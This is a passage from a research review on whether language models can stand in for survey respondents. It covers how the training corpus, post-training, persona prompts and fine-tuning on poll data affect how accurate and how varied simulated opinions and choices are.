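Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing predictions in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They took BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia and books, and trained separate copies further on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. A week of news from one outlet averaged 384 articles. They then compared each copy with Pew respondents who named the same outlet as their main source of news.

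BERT fills in missing words, so the researchers turned survey questions into incomplete sentences. One stated that requiring most businesses to close was "[BLANK] in order to address the coronavirus outbreak". They measured how much training on the news raised or lowered the probability of "necessary", "unnecessary" and their synonyms. Across questions and outlets, these scores correlated at 0.458 with the share of respondents who chose each answer, compared with 0.274 for BERT without this news training.

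This suggests that text from a group's own news sources can improve predictions of its opinions. But BERT's original training text contained nothing about the coronavirus, so training on any news about it might have helped. A sharper test would be whether the Fox News copy predicts Fox viewers' answers better than the CNN copy does. Even after a statistical model converted the scores into percentages, the predictions missed the real shares by about 24 percentage points, which is far too inaccurate to replace a poll.

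The improvement also depended on the subject. In a second test, on consumer confidence, the correlation between scores and survey answers was only 0.104 overall. It was 0.376 for questions about how the wider economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. News reports contain far more information about the national economy than about individual readers' finances.

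Chu and colleagues matched the text to what people read, not what they wrote, so their results do not show whether training on more text by rural people, for example, would improve predictions of rural opinion. Other researchers have trained models on survey answers, but that tests a way of correcting predictions rather than the effect of who writes the corpus.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers could test how a corpus's writers affect a model by training several copies on text that differs only in who wrote it. Suppose again that half of a country's adults live in cities and half in the countryside, and that 70% of city adults and 40% of rural adults support a policy. The share of text written by rural adults could be 5% for one copy, 20% for another and 50% for a third, with the same total amount of text and the same mix of topics, dates and document types.

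Each copy would answer one question about its own view of the policy and another about what percentage of rural adults support it. The table gives the expected results if each copy reproduced the text's mix of opinions when giving its own view, but also learned perfectly what each group writes.

| Rural share of the text | Default support, if writers are typical of their group | Estimate of rural support, if rural writers are typical | Estimate of rural support, if 55% of rural writers support the policy |
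|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.5% | 40% | 55% |
| 20% | 64% | 40% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 40% | 55% |

The default opinion would move by 13.5 points, while the estimate of rural support would not change. A real model would learn imperfectly, so extra rural text could improve its estimate, and the experiment would show how much text is enough. But if rural writers were unlike their neighbours, more text by similar people would leave the estimate 15 points too high. To test for this, the researchers would also need to train copies on text by rural people who seldom post, perhaps collected by paying them to write.

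The researchers would have to remove published polls on the test questions from the text, since a copy could otherwise repeat the results. They should test the copies before and after identical post-training, to see whether the post-training hides or enlarges the differences. They should also train each version more than once, because chance differences between training runs could be mistaken for an effect of the writers. Finally, they should compare the copies with a probability sample of city and rural adults, interviewed soon after the latest text in the corpus.

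Waight and colleagues considered training many large models from scratch on different mixes of text, but say it would cost too much. Smaller models would be affordable, and Andreas's encyclopedia experiment is a small version of this with invented authors. However, a large model may be better than a small one at distinguishing groups of writers, in which case its predictions would depend less on how much each group wrote. Continuing to pretrain an existing large model would also be cheap, but it would give the newest text too much influence, as it probably did with Llama 2.

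Finding text by the right people may be as difficult as paying for the training. The researchers could recruit writers from a survey panel, but few members may have written enough to train a model. The researchers might have to use the members' posts to find similar writers in a much larger corpus.

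## Comparisons before and after post-training

A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pretraining corpus. If they answer a survey differently, the cause is either post-training or the way researchers worded the questions, since a base model needs a document to continue rather than the instruction an assistant needs. The developers of some open models publish a copy of the model after each stage of training, so researchers can also check which stage an error first appears in.

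Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Preference tuning then makes it more likely to produce the kinds of replies that people or other models rate highly. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

Suppose a base model supports a policy in 55% of its answers. Post-training could raise this to 65% because the raters liked replies in favour of the policy. It could also teach the model to give its more likely answer every time, which would raise support to 100% even if the raters had no view on the policy. Refusals can also distort the result. If 1,000 synthetic respondents would split evenly on the policy, but 300 of the opponents decline to answer, support among the remaining 700 is 71%.

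### Whose preferences the model learns

The people who write the example replies and rate the answers are a second group not sampled to represent a population. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI described the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most later datasets of human-written preferences don't describe who the raters were. Often another language model does the rating. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied had learned from GPT-4's ratings, and the example dialogues for one of the three, Zephyr, were 99.9% English.

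Ryan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on 245 survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA that were asked in seven countries. After post-training, every model's agreement with American opinion rose relative to its agreement with opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's similarity score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Nigeria than for the United States, while Llama 2 Chat's was 3.5 points higher for the United States. The United States' lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Relative agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil hardly changed.

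The base models may look neutral between countries partly because they did not clearly favor any answer. Ryan and colleagues used answer probabilities, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these are close to evenly split in base models after correction for answer order.

Chat models do not always adopt raters' preferences. Starling, another of the four chat models, was trained with a reward model, a program trained to score replies as a rater would. Ryan and colleagues gave the reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and ranked the countries by its scores. For the countries Gallup had also asked about, this ranking correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in 2017. But Starling's own ranking stayed close to that of its base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that, on subjects post-training does not cover, a model keeps the preferences it learned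 in pretraining.

Post-training can determine a model's answers on the subjects it covers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same pretraining corpus but were given different mixes of partisan examples in supervised fine-tuning. On the questions that the fine-tuning covered, three of the copies scored 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98 for agreement with Democratic positions.

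The effect of ordinary post-training is less uniform. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's post-trained models had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training moved OLMo-2-7B's answers closer to those in the World Values Survey but further from those in OpinionQA. Some leanings are also present before post-training. The political stances of OLMo 3's base model, for example, already matched those of its corpus.

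### The loss of variety

The evidence that post-training makes answers less varied is stronger. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through the three stages that turned it into Tulu 3, an open assistant. At each stage, the model was given short descriptions of individual respondents in twelve countries, including their values and religion, and predicted how they had answered six World Values Survey questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

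| Stage | Exact answers correct (%) | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved the overall spread of answers but barely improved accuracy. Much of the base model's variety may have been noise, because giving every respondent the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. Still, the base model's distributions were closer to the human distributions than those of any other model in the study, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.

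The gap between Western and other countries also appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. This counts against explaining the gap only by a shortage of Nigerian or Bangladeshi text, which should already affect the base model. The corpus and post-training could have produced the gap together. The corpus may have taught the model too little to tell one Nigerian from another, and random variation in its answers could have hidden this until post-training removed the variation, leaving the same answer for nearly everyone. Ziaei did not measure how much text came from each country, and a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had almost no such gap.

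Some loss of spread is normal, as with conventional statistical models. Ziaei calculates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep only about 31% of the real spread.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o the same OpinionQA question 50 times under the same persona prompt to test whether a synthetic respondent's answers vary. The answer never changed in 57% of the 100 combinations of persona and question. They then gave several open models artificial tasks, such as choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured the share of answers on the wrong option. The error was 20% for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for the assistant. It was 17% for a version trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, so further training alone did not cause the assistant's higher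 error.

Jang and colleagues also moved the base model's internal numbers toward the assistant's, a quarter of the difference at a time, and the error rose as they moved further. This is good evidence that the changes caused the increase in error, although the tasks stated the right distribution and did not require knowledge of public opinion.

It is less clear which stage does the most damage. In OLMo 2, Jang and colleagues found that the error grew at every stage, while Ziaei found that almost all the loss occurred at the first. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which studied how similar different models' short answers are, found a pattern like Ziaei's. The variety of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, equivalent to going from about 59 equally common answers to about five, and changed little afterwards. Part of that fall came from the model learning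 to answer the question at all.

### Answering in character or stating percentages

Post-training can make one way of predicting opinion worse and another better. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, the models answered in their own words as members of the public or of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's options. In the other, the models estimated what percentage of people chose each option. The table gives the average share of answers on the wrong option.

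| Model | In character, base (%) | In character, post-trained (%) | Stated percentages, base (%) | Stated percentages, post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Post-training added 12 to 20 percentage points to the error of in-character answers. The base models already had an error of 25 to 27 points, which cannot simply be attributed to the corpus, because an even split across the options would have an error of 27.1. On this measure, the base models did about as well as a model with no information. They did have some information, since they beat an even split in 20 of 21 comparisons when the score took the order of the options into account.

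The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained versions roughly doubled them. This may help explain why Pew's digital twins exaggerated group differences. A large gap between two simulated groups may be an effect of post-training, even if the corpus describes both groups fairly.

Answering in character may make the strongest current models only slightly less accurate. Claude Fable 5.2's answers as sixteen personas were worth almost as many respondents as the percentages it stated. However, no one outside Anthropic can compare it with its base model.

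### Refusals and socially approved answers

Post-training often teaches models to avoid offensive statements, which is a problem for modeling people who hold offensive views. One question Ziaei used asks how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A version of Tulu 3 with extra training on survey answers predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o, without that training, also gave the same answer for everyone. Respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.31 in Bangladesh.

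The most common human answer was also 1, so a model that always gave the most likely answer would have made the same predictions even without a bias toward socially approved answers. The corpus could also contribute, since people who think such violence is justifiable may rarely say so in public.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for the same tendency on ten questions from the American National Election Studies. They classified the answers by social approval, for example counting increased government help with health insurance as approved and reduced help as disapproved. Three post-trained models' answers leaned towards the approved options.

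Nine of the ten questions had a clearly approved answer, and left-leaning respondents favoured it on all nine. A model that chose these answers could therefore have a liberal bias or a preference for approved answers. Questions on which left and right mostly agree, such as the one on drug addiction, would help to separate the two. Chapala and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show whether the lean came from post-training.

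*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three standard open models with variants lacking refusal training. Each model received a Taiwanese respondent's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, some demographic facts about the person and the overall distribution of answers. It then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions.

| Model | Correct, standard (%) | Correct, variant (%) | Spread, standard | Spread, variant |
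|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 | 45.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 | 52.0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 | 45.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

If refusal training were a major cause of the errors, the variants without it should have been more accurate, but none was more accurate overall. On the most sensitive question, whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, Gemma's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 18.5% without refusal training, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%. The spread increased in one variant and fell in the other two. A conventional statistical model trained on real answers kept 0.72 of the spread, less than the standard versions of gpt-oss and Qwen did. The variants had still been through the rest of post-training, so this comparison tests only one part of it.

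Post-training can also change which answer a model considers most likely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's responses in psychology experiments. The models' top choice was right less often, which would not have happened if their answers had only become more concentrated. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) suggests that post-training pulls predictions towards what people ought to do. Both studies concern behaviour, but a similar pull on survey questions would produce too many socially approved answers.

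### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) offer the strongest alternative to the corpus account. They found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased and varied too little on each topic, and that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They call this pattern machine bias and conclude that critics are right to distrust simulated respondents, but probably for the wrong reasons. *Synthetic social data* (2025) explains that the finding contradicts the idea that models mainly reflect the views of dominant social groups. If a model resembles educated liberals on one question and nobody in particular on the next, its errors don't come from repeating the opinions of an over-represented group.

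However, too little variety in a model's answers can make it hard to match any group. If a model gives the same answer every time, its distribution of answers will be far from that of every group whose members disagree, including the group that wrote most of its corpus.

Post-training can also make a steady bias look random. If a corpus makes a base model 5 points too liberal on each of three questions, and post-training then makes the model always give its likelier answer, the model's errors on those questions can differ in size and direction.

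| Public support for the liberal answer | Base model | Post-trained model | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 0% | −40 points |
| 48% | 53% | 100% | +52 points |
| 60% | 65% | 100% | +40 points |

The final errors are large and go in both directions, although the corpus leaned the same way each time. The corpus changed the result only on the second question, because the model would have answered 0% without the corpus's 5-point lean. In this example, a slanted corpus therefore matters most when the public is almost evenly divided.

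Machine bias and the corpus account can both hold in this way only if base models err in a consistent direction and their post-trained versions usually give the base model's most likely answer. *The One-Word Census* offers some support for the second condition, since OLMo's base model already gave high probability to the answers that became dominant. But there are exceptions, such as "serendipity". When asked to pick a word, OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning the word was the most common choice, at 14%. It appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples.

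The bias is also unlikely to be entirely random, because Ceron and colleagues found that several models leaned left across a range of policies. Corpora and post-training could each cause this shared lean, and the corpus probably matters more on subjects that post-training doesn't address. Post-training better explains the loss of variety, at least when models answer in character. The scatter between topics could arise because post-training exaggerates small leads, because it introduces preferences of its own, or because of how the questions are worded. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to compare the errors of base and post-trained models topic by topic, on questions where the corpus's balance of opinion is known.

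## Tests on choices and behaviour

Language models may predict people's choices less well than their opinions. People put their opinions into words, but they make most choices, such as what to buy or how much to give to charity, without writing anything down. Someone who has bought the same toothpaste for ten years, for example, has probably never explained why.

People also write more about unusual choices. Suppose 900 of a toothpaste's 1,000 buyers are happy with it. If 1% of them and 18% of the 100 unhappy buyers post a review, there will be 9 good reviews and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of the reviews will be bad although 90% of the buyers are happy. Voting is a partial exception, since a person's party nearly determines their vote and pollsters publish detailed results.

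### Opinions and paid choices from the same people

The most direct comparison comes from the experiment with 1,052 American adults that Hou and Wang reviewed. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked the participants for their opinions and had them play five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers and choices. The games column gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

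| Source of the prediction | Correct answers on opinions (%) | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35 | 0.39 |
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3 | 0.28 |
| Claude, given demographic facts | 60.4 | 0.27 |
| Claude, given interviews and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.21 |

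Claude predicted opinions much better when it was given a two-hour interview and hundreds of survey answers, but it predicted choices no better. In the games, it did about as well as a program that assumed everyone made the average choice. There was also less room to improve on choices, because people's own choices changed considerably in two weeks. The trained version of Qwen had a lower error mainly because it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

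Claude's simulated players chose the most profitable option too often. The corpus could be responsible, since economics textbooks explain the most profitable move in such games and few ordinary players write about what they did. Post-training on problems with a correct answer could have the same effect. Park and colleagues suggest another explanation, that interviews show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

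### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can use a language model to estimate how much a message or policy will change what people say or do. They have the model answer as a set of people who have read the message and as a similar set who have not. The difference between the two average answers is the predicted effect.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that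 were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the predictions were not simply memorised results.

However, the predicted effects were too large. If three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too big. Such a model can help a campaign choose its best message but not decide whether the message is worth paying for. In five experiments by Park and colleagues, simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were typically 4.9 times too large, even when the simulations used the interviews and survey answers.

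Accurate predictions of effects are weak evidence that a corpus represents a population well. Suppose 50% of people support a policy before reading a message and 54% after, and a model estimates 62% and 66%. Both estimates are 12 points too high, but the errors cancel, so the model predicts the 4-point effect exactly. Comparisons in the Facebook vaccine survey were more accurate than its totals for the same reason.

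Models reproduce main effects better than interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but 47% of the interactions. If an advertisement works on young people but puts off older ones, that difference is an interaction, and a company choosing its audience would need to predict it.

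Field experiments are a better test of behaviour because they record what people do in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 such experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 field experiments with about the same overall accuracy, but lower accuracy for studies on gender or in non-Western settings. The lower accuracy in non-Western settings could be because the corpus contains less about people there, or because it contains fewer published experiments from those places. The models may also have been trained on some of the results, since the experiments were already published.

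### Trees planted in 62 countries

The largest international test used an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of eleven messages or exercises, or none. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and how many trees, from none to eight, the participant earned by working on a task. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predict all three outcomes from each person's profile.

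The language models' predictions were off by about 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale for individuals' beliefs and policy support, and by 41 to 43 for the number of trees. Two conventional statistical models trained on the real answers also had their largest errors on the trees, so this result does not prove that text is a poor guide to behaviour. The language models were nearly as accurate about individuals as the conventional models, but their error in estimating the effects of the messages was about 9 points, twice that of the conventional models.

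The models seem to have inferred what people did from what they believed. The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The researchers also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but its predictions about tree planting changed in no consistent direction.

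Li and Ji suggest that the problem is partly a lack of experience. The models' estimates were more accurate for messages about social norms, which people often put into words, than for exercises such as writing a letter from one's future self. If they are right, adding text by other groups of writers would help only if those writers wrote more about what they do.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model directly on choices. In 2025 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in Nature. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). They said Centaur could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that this claim drew methodological criticism.

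One reason for doubt is that the data record each person's choices in order. Someone who has picked the left-hand option five times in a row may well pick it again, and a model can learn to repeat such patterns without learning why people choose as they do. A model that has learned only to repeat such patterns should do badly at predicting a new person's first choice in an unfamiliar situation.

An independent test supports the same conclusion but does not prove it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used Centaur to simulate particular Americans in new studies and found it less accurate than GPT-4.1. They note that the cause could be the older Llama model on which Centaur is built, or the format of their questions.

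Centaur's accuracy is little evidence of how well web text represents people, because the extra training on experiments supplied choices that the web lacks. That training could even hide a weakness in the original corpus. The experiments also have unrepresentative samples, since psychologists recruit most of their participants in rich Western countries.

### Digital twins in new studies

Peng and colleagues simulated people from the sample described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). This representative sample of 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions over four sessions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. Digital twins built from these answers predicted answers to held-back questions with an accuracy of about 0.72, which is 88% of people's accuracy in matching their own earlier answers. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range,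 so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 took part. The researchers measured accuracy in the same way and also calculated a correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

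| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of earlier answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. For example, suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If twins built from demographic facts answer 3 for both, the average error is 1. Twins built with the earlier answers as well might answer 3 and 5. The average error is still 1, but the answers are now in the right order.

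Published studies in the training corpus probably made the twins look better on familiar questions. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment and none in a newly designed one. A company's test of a new product is like the new experiment, because the corpus contains no published results for it.

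### Stated intentions and reported tastes

Maier and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, simulated the respondents to 57 purchase-intent surveys on personal-care products, which had drawn 9,300 human responses. The simulated customers described in words how likely they were to buy, and the researchers converted the descriptions into ratings. This method reached 90% of the reliability that people show when asked twice. But it predicts stated intentions, and many people who say they will buy a new shampoo never do, so a model could match the surveys perfectly and still forecast sales badly.

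Simulated survey answers can be stable over time and still differ from people's answers. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The most careful method of generating respondents passed 86% of the checks for consistency between waves, compared with 87% for people. Yet average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated samples. The study made this comparison with the human samples as a whole, so it does not show whether the simulations were less accurate for some groups than for others.

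Repetition does not remove a consistent bias, as in the big data paradox, and such a bias must cause most of the disagreement with people. It could have come from the corpus, post-training or the instructions for creating the respondents.

*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the corpus. Three models answered as 9,249 Americans who had reported in a 2012 survey which of 17 music genres they liked. The simulated respondents liked more genres than the real ones did. The corpus could cause this error, because people who enjoy reggae write about it far more than people who are indifferent to it. Training assistants to be agreeable could also cause it.

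Ma and colleagues tested whether the models were more accurate for respondents who were more similar to the Western, educated and rich people whom researchers believe dominate the corpora. Similarity to this group explained the errors poorly. The simulated respondents also reproduced outdated links between social class and musical taste. A model might learn these links from old writing about who goes to the opera, in which case the age of the text would affect accuracy as well as who wrote it.

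### Differences between groups and countries

Most of these tests measure only overall accuracy, and none compares a model's errors with the amount of text each group wrote. Breakdowns by group or country come closest to showing whether the make-up of the corpus affects accuracy.

Peng and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative training text may explain why their twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. The twins were also more accurate for political moderates and people who attended religious services moderately often, but a simpler explanation for this is that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Answers that stay near the middle of the scale will be closer to those of moderate people.

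Park and colleagues' results show that an education gap in accuracy can come partly from how consistently people answer. When Claude had only demographic facts, its accuracy on opinions differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups. The groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, and no method can predict an answer that changes at random. With interviews and survey answers, the accuracy gap fell to 2.7 points. Claude may have learned too little from its corpus about what less educated people typically think, but it could use what they said about themselves. In the economic games, most gaps between political, racial and gender groups were no larger than chance would produce.

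Across the 62 countries in the climate experiment, national wealth and internet use did not consistently predict how accurate the models were. Changes to the prompts improved predictions of individual answers more in countries with more internet use, which would fit a shortage of training text from the other countries. But Li and Ji found no such pattern in predictions of the messages' effects, and they attribute much of the improvement for individual answers to statistical features of the task, such as a country's average answer. The three models were small and already old when tested.

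Testing economic choices in several languages would help separate the influence of a language's writers from that of a country's wealth. Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in various languages to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both models were less patient than people. The models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a future tense, and some economists have reported the same pattern among people. The models could have learned this from what German and Chinese speakers write about saving and planning, or from English-language articles about the economists' theory.

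## Trials of correction by prompting and retraining

People who want better predictions from a language model can change its instructions, train it further, or train a new one on a different corpus. Changing the instructions costs almost nothing but doesn't alter the model. A new corpus could change everything the model learns, but the developer would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

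### Persona prompts

A persona prompt is meant to reweight the corpus in effect, without changing it. When the prompt describes a 70-year-old farmer, the model should favour continuations that such a farmer might write, even if students wrote a hundred times as much of the corpus as farmers did. This could correct the balance between groups, but it cannot supply the opinions of farmers who never write, and it does not help with a bias that affects every persona in the same way.

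Suchecki and Florès found a bias of this kind in their 14,000 simulated Europeans. On 12 of 15 questions, the average answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini were wrong in the same direction. The simulated people were more interested in politics, more worried about climate change and keener on redistribution than the real people they were based on, and they were less religious. The average error was about half a standard deviation of the human answers. Prompting with 31 facts about each person did not remove the bias, whether it came from the corpus or from post-training.

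It is unclear whether longer profiles help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding traits made the answers more realistic, and in which the three most important traits worked as well as a list that combined demographic facts, ideology and 16 random traits. According to *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), combined traits can interact or make a model's answers collapse, depending on the task.

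Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested profiles with several traits on American respondents to the World Values Survey, using two open models and more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The profiles brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers significantly worse. Accuracy barely changed on most questions; it fell mainly on a few questions and for the under-represented groups that most need correction.

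One reason is that a model can rely too heavily on a profile, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. Relative to the total variation in real people's answers, the variation between profiles was 19% for real people, 62% for Gemini's simulated people and 47% for GPT-5-mini's. On whether children should learn obedience, the variation between profiles in both models exceeded the total variation among real people.

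This extra reliance did not make the simulated people's answers more like those of the real people. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the people it was simulating, and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. A conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.44 using the same traits, so the profiles contained useful information that the language models used poorly.

The models seem to have relied most on the line in the profile that most resembled the question. For example, each profile stated how much the person valued equal treatment. Among real people, this value accounted for 14% of the traits' power to predict support for reducing income differences, while country accounted for 36%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, the value accounted for 67%. Someone can value equal treatment highly and still oppose redistribution, but few of the simulated people did. The prompt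 may have exaggerated the effect by listing personal values just before the question.

Suchecki and Florès then removed the three most influential traits for each question from 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's profiles. The variation that the profiles explained fell by almost half, but the 28 remaining traits became more influential, accounting for 0.230 of variation, up from 0.184. When they hid only the most influential trait, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. GPT-5-mini did not respond to missing information with the variety found among real people, and asking it the same question repeatedly did not produce that variety either. The differences between runs amounted to only 12% of the human variation that the traits left unexplained.

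A persona prompt can therefore move a model's answers towards those of a group, but much of the movement may come from what the model associates with the group's label. Interviews and earlier survey answers give the model more information about the individual, as Park and colleagues found, but researchers have to question real people first to collect them.

### Training on survey answers

Further training can change how a model uses the description of a group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on published polls for this purpose. They point out that web text rarely includes both an opinion and its writer's group, while pollsters record both and weight respondents to resemble the population.

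Their dataset, SubPOP, takes 3,229 training questions from 53 of Pew's surveys. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers in 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Muslims and people who did not finish high school. The model receives the name of a group and a question, and puts a probability on each answer. The training procedure then adjusts a small set of numbers added to the model to reduce this loss, summed over the possible answers:

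loss = sum of [human share × log(human share / model's probability)]

Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a policy. A model that predicts 55 to 45 has a loss of 0.005, and one that predicts 90 to 10 has a loss of 0.311. If the model gave the minority answer no probability, the loss would be infinite. The procedure therefore heavily penalizes predictions that a divided group is unanimous.

Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from Pew surveys left out of the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, so lower is better.

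| Source of the prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, Llama 2 7B predicted survey answers hardly better than an even split across the options would. Across four models, training reduced the distance between predicted and actual answers by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, compared with each model's best prompt. (Suh and colleagues give 46% as the largest reduction, which does not match the distances they report.) Putting five similar questions and their results in the prompt helped much less than training. Even after training, Llama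 3 70B's predictions were about three times as far from the public's answers as a second sample of people would be.

The improvement was similar for every group. Training Llama 2 7B closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between its prompted answers and the human limit for all 22 groups, averaging 47%. It also closed 45% of the gap for age groups, although SubPOP's training data included no age groups. The model may simply have learned what Americans in general think, since the national result is a good guess for most groups.

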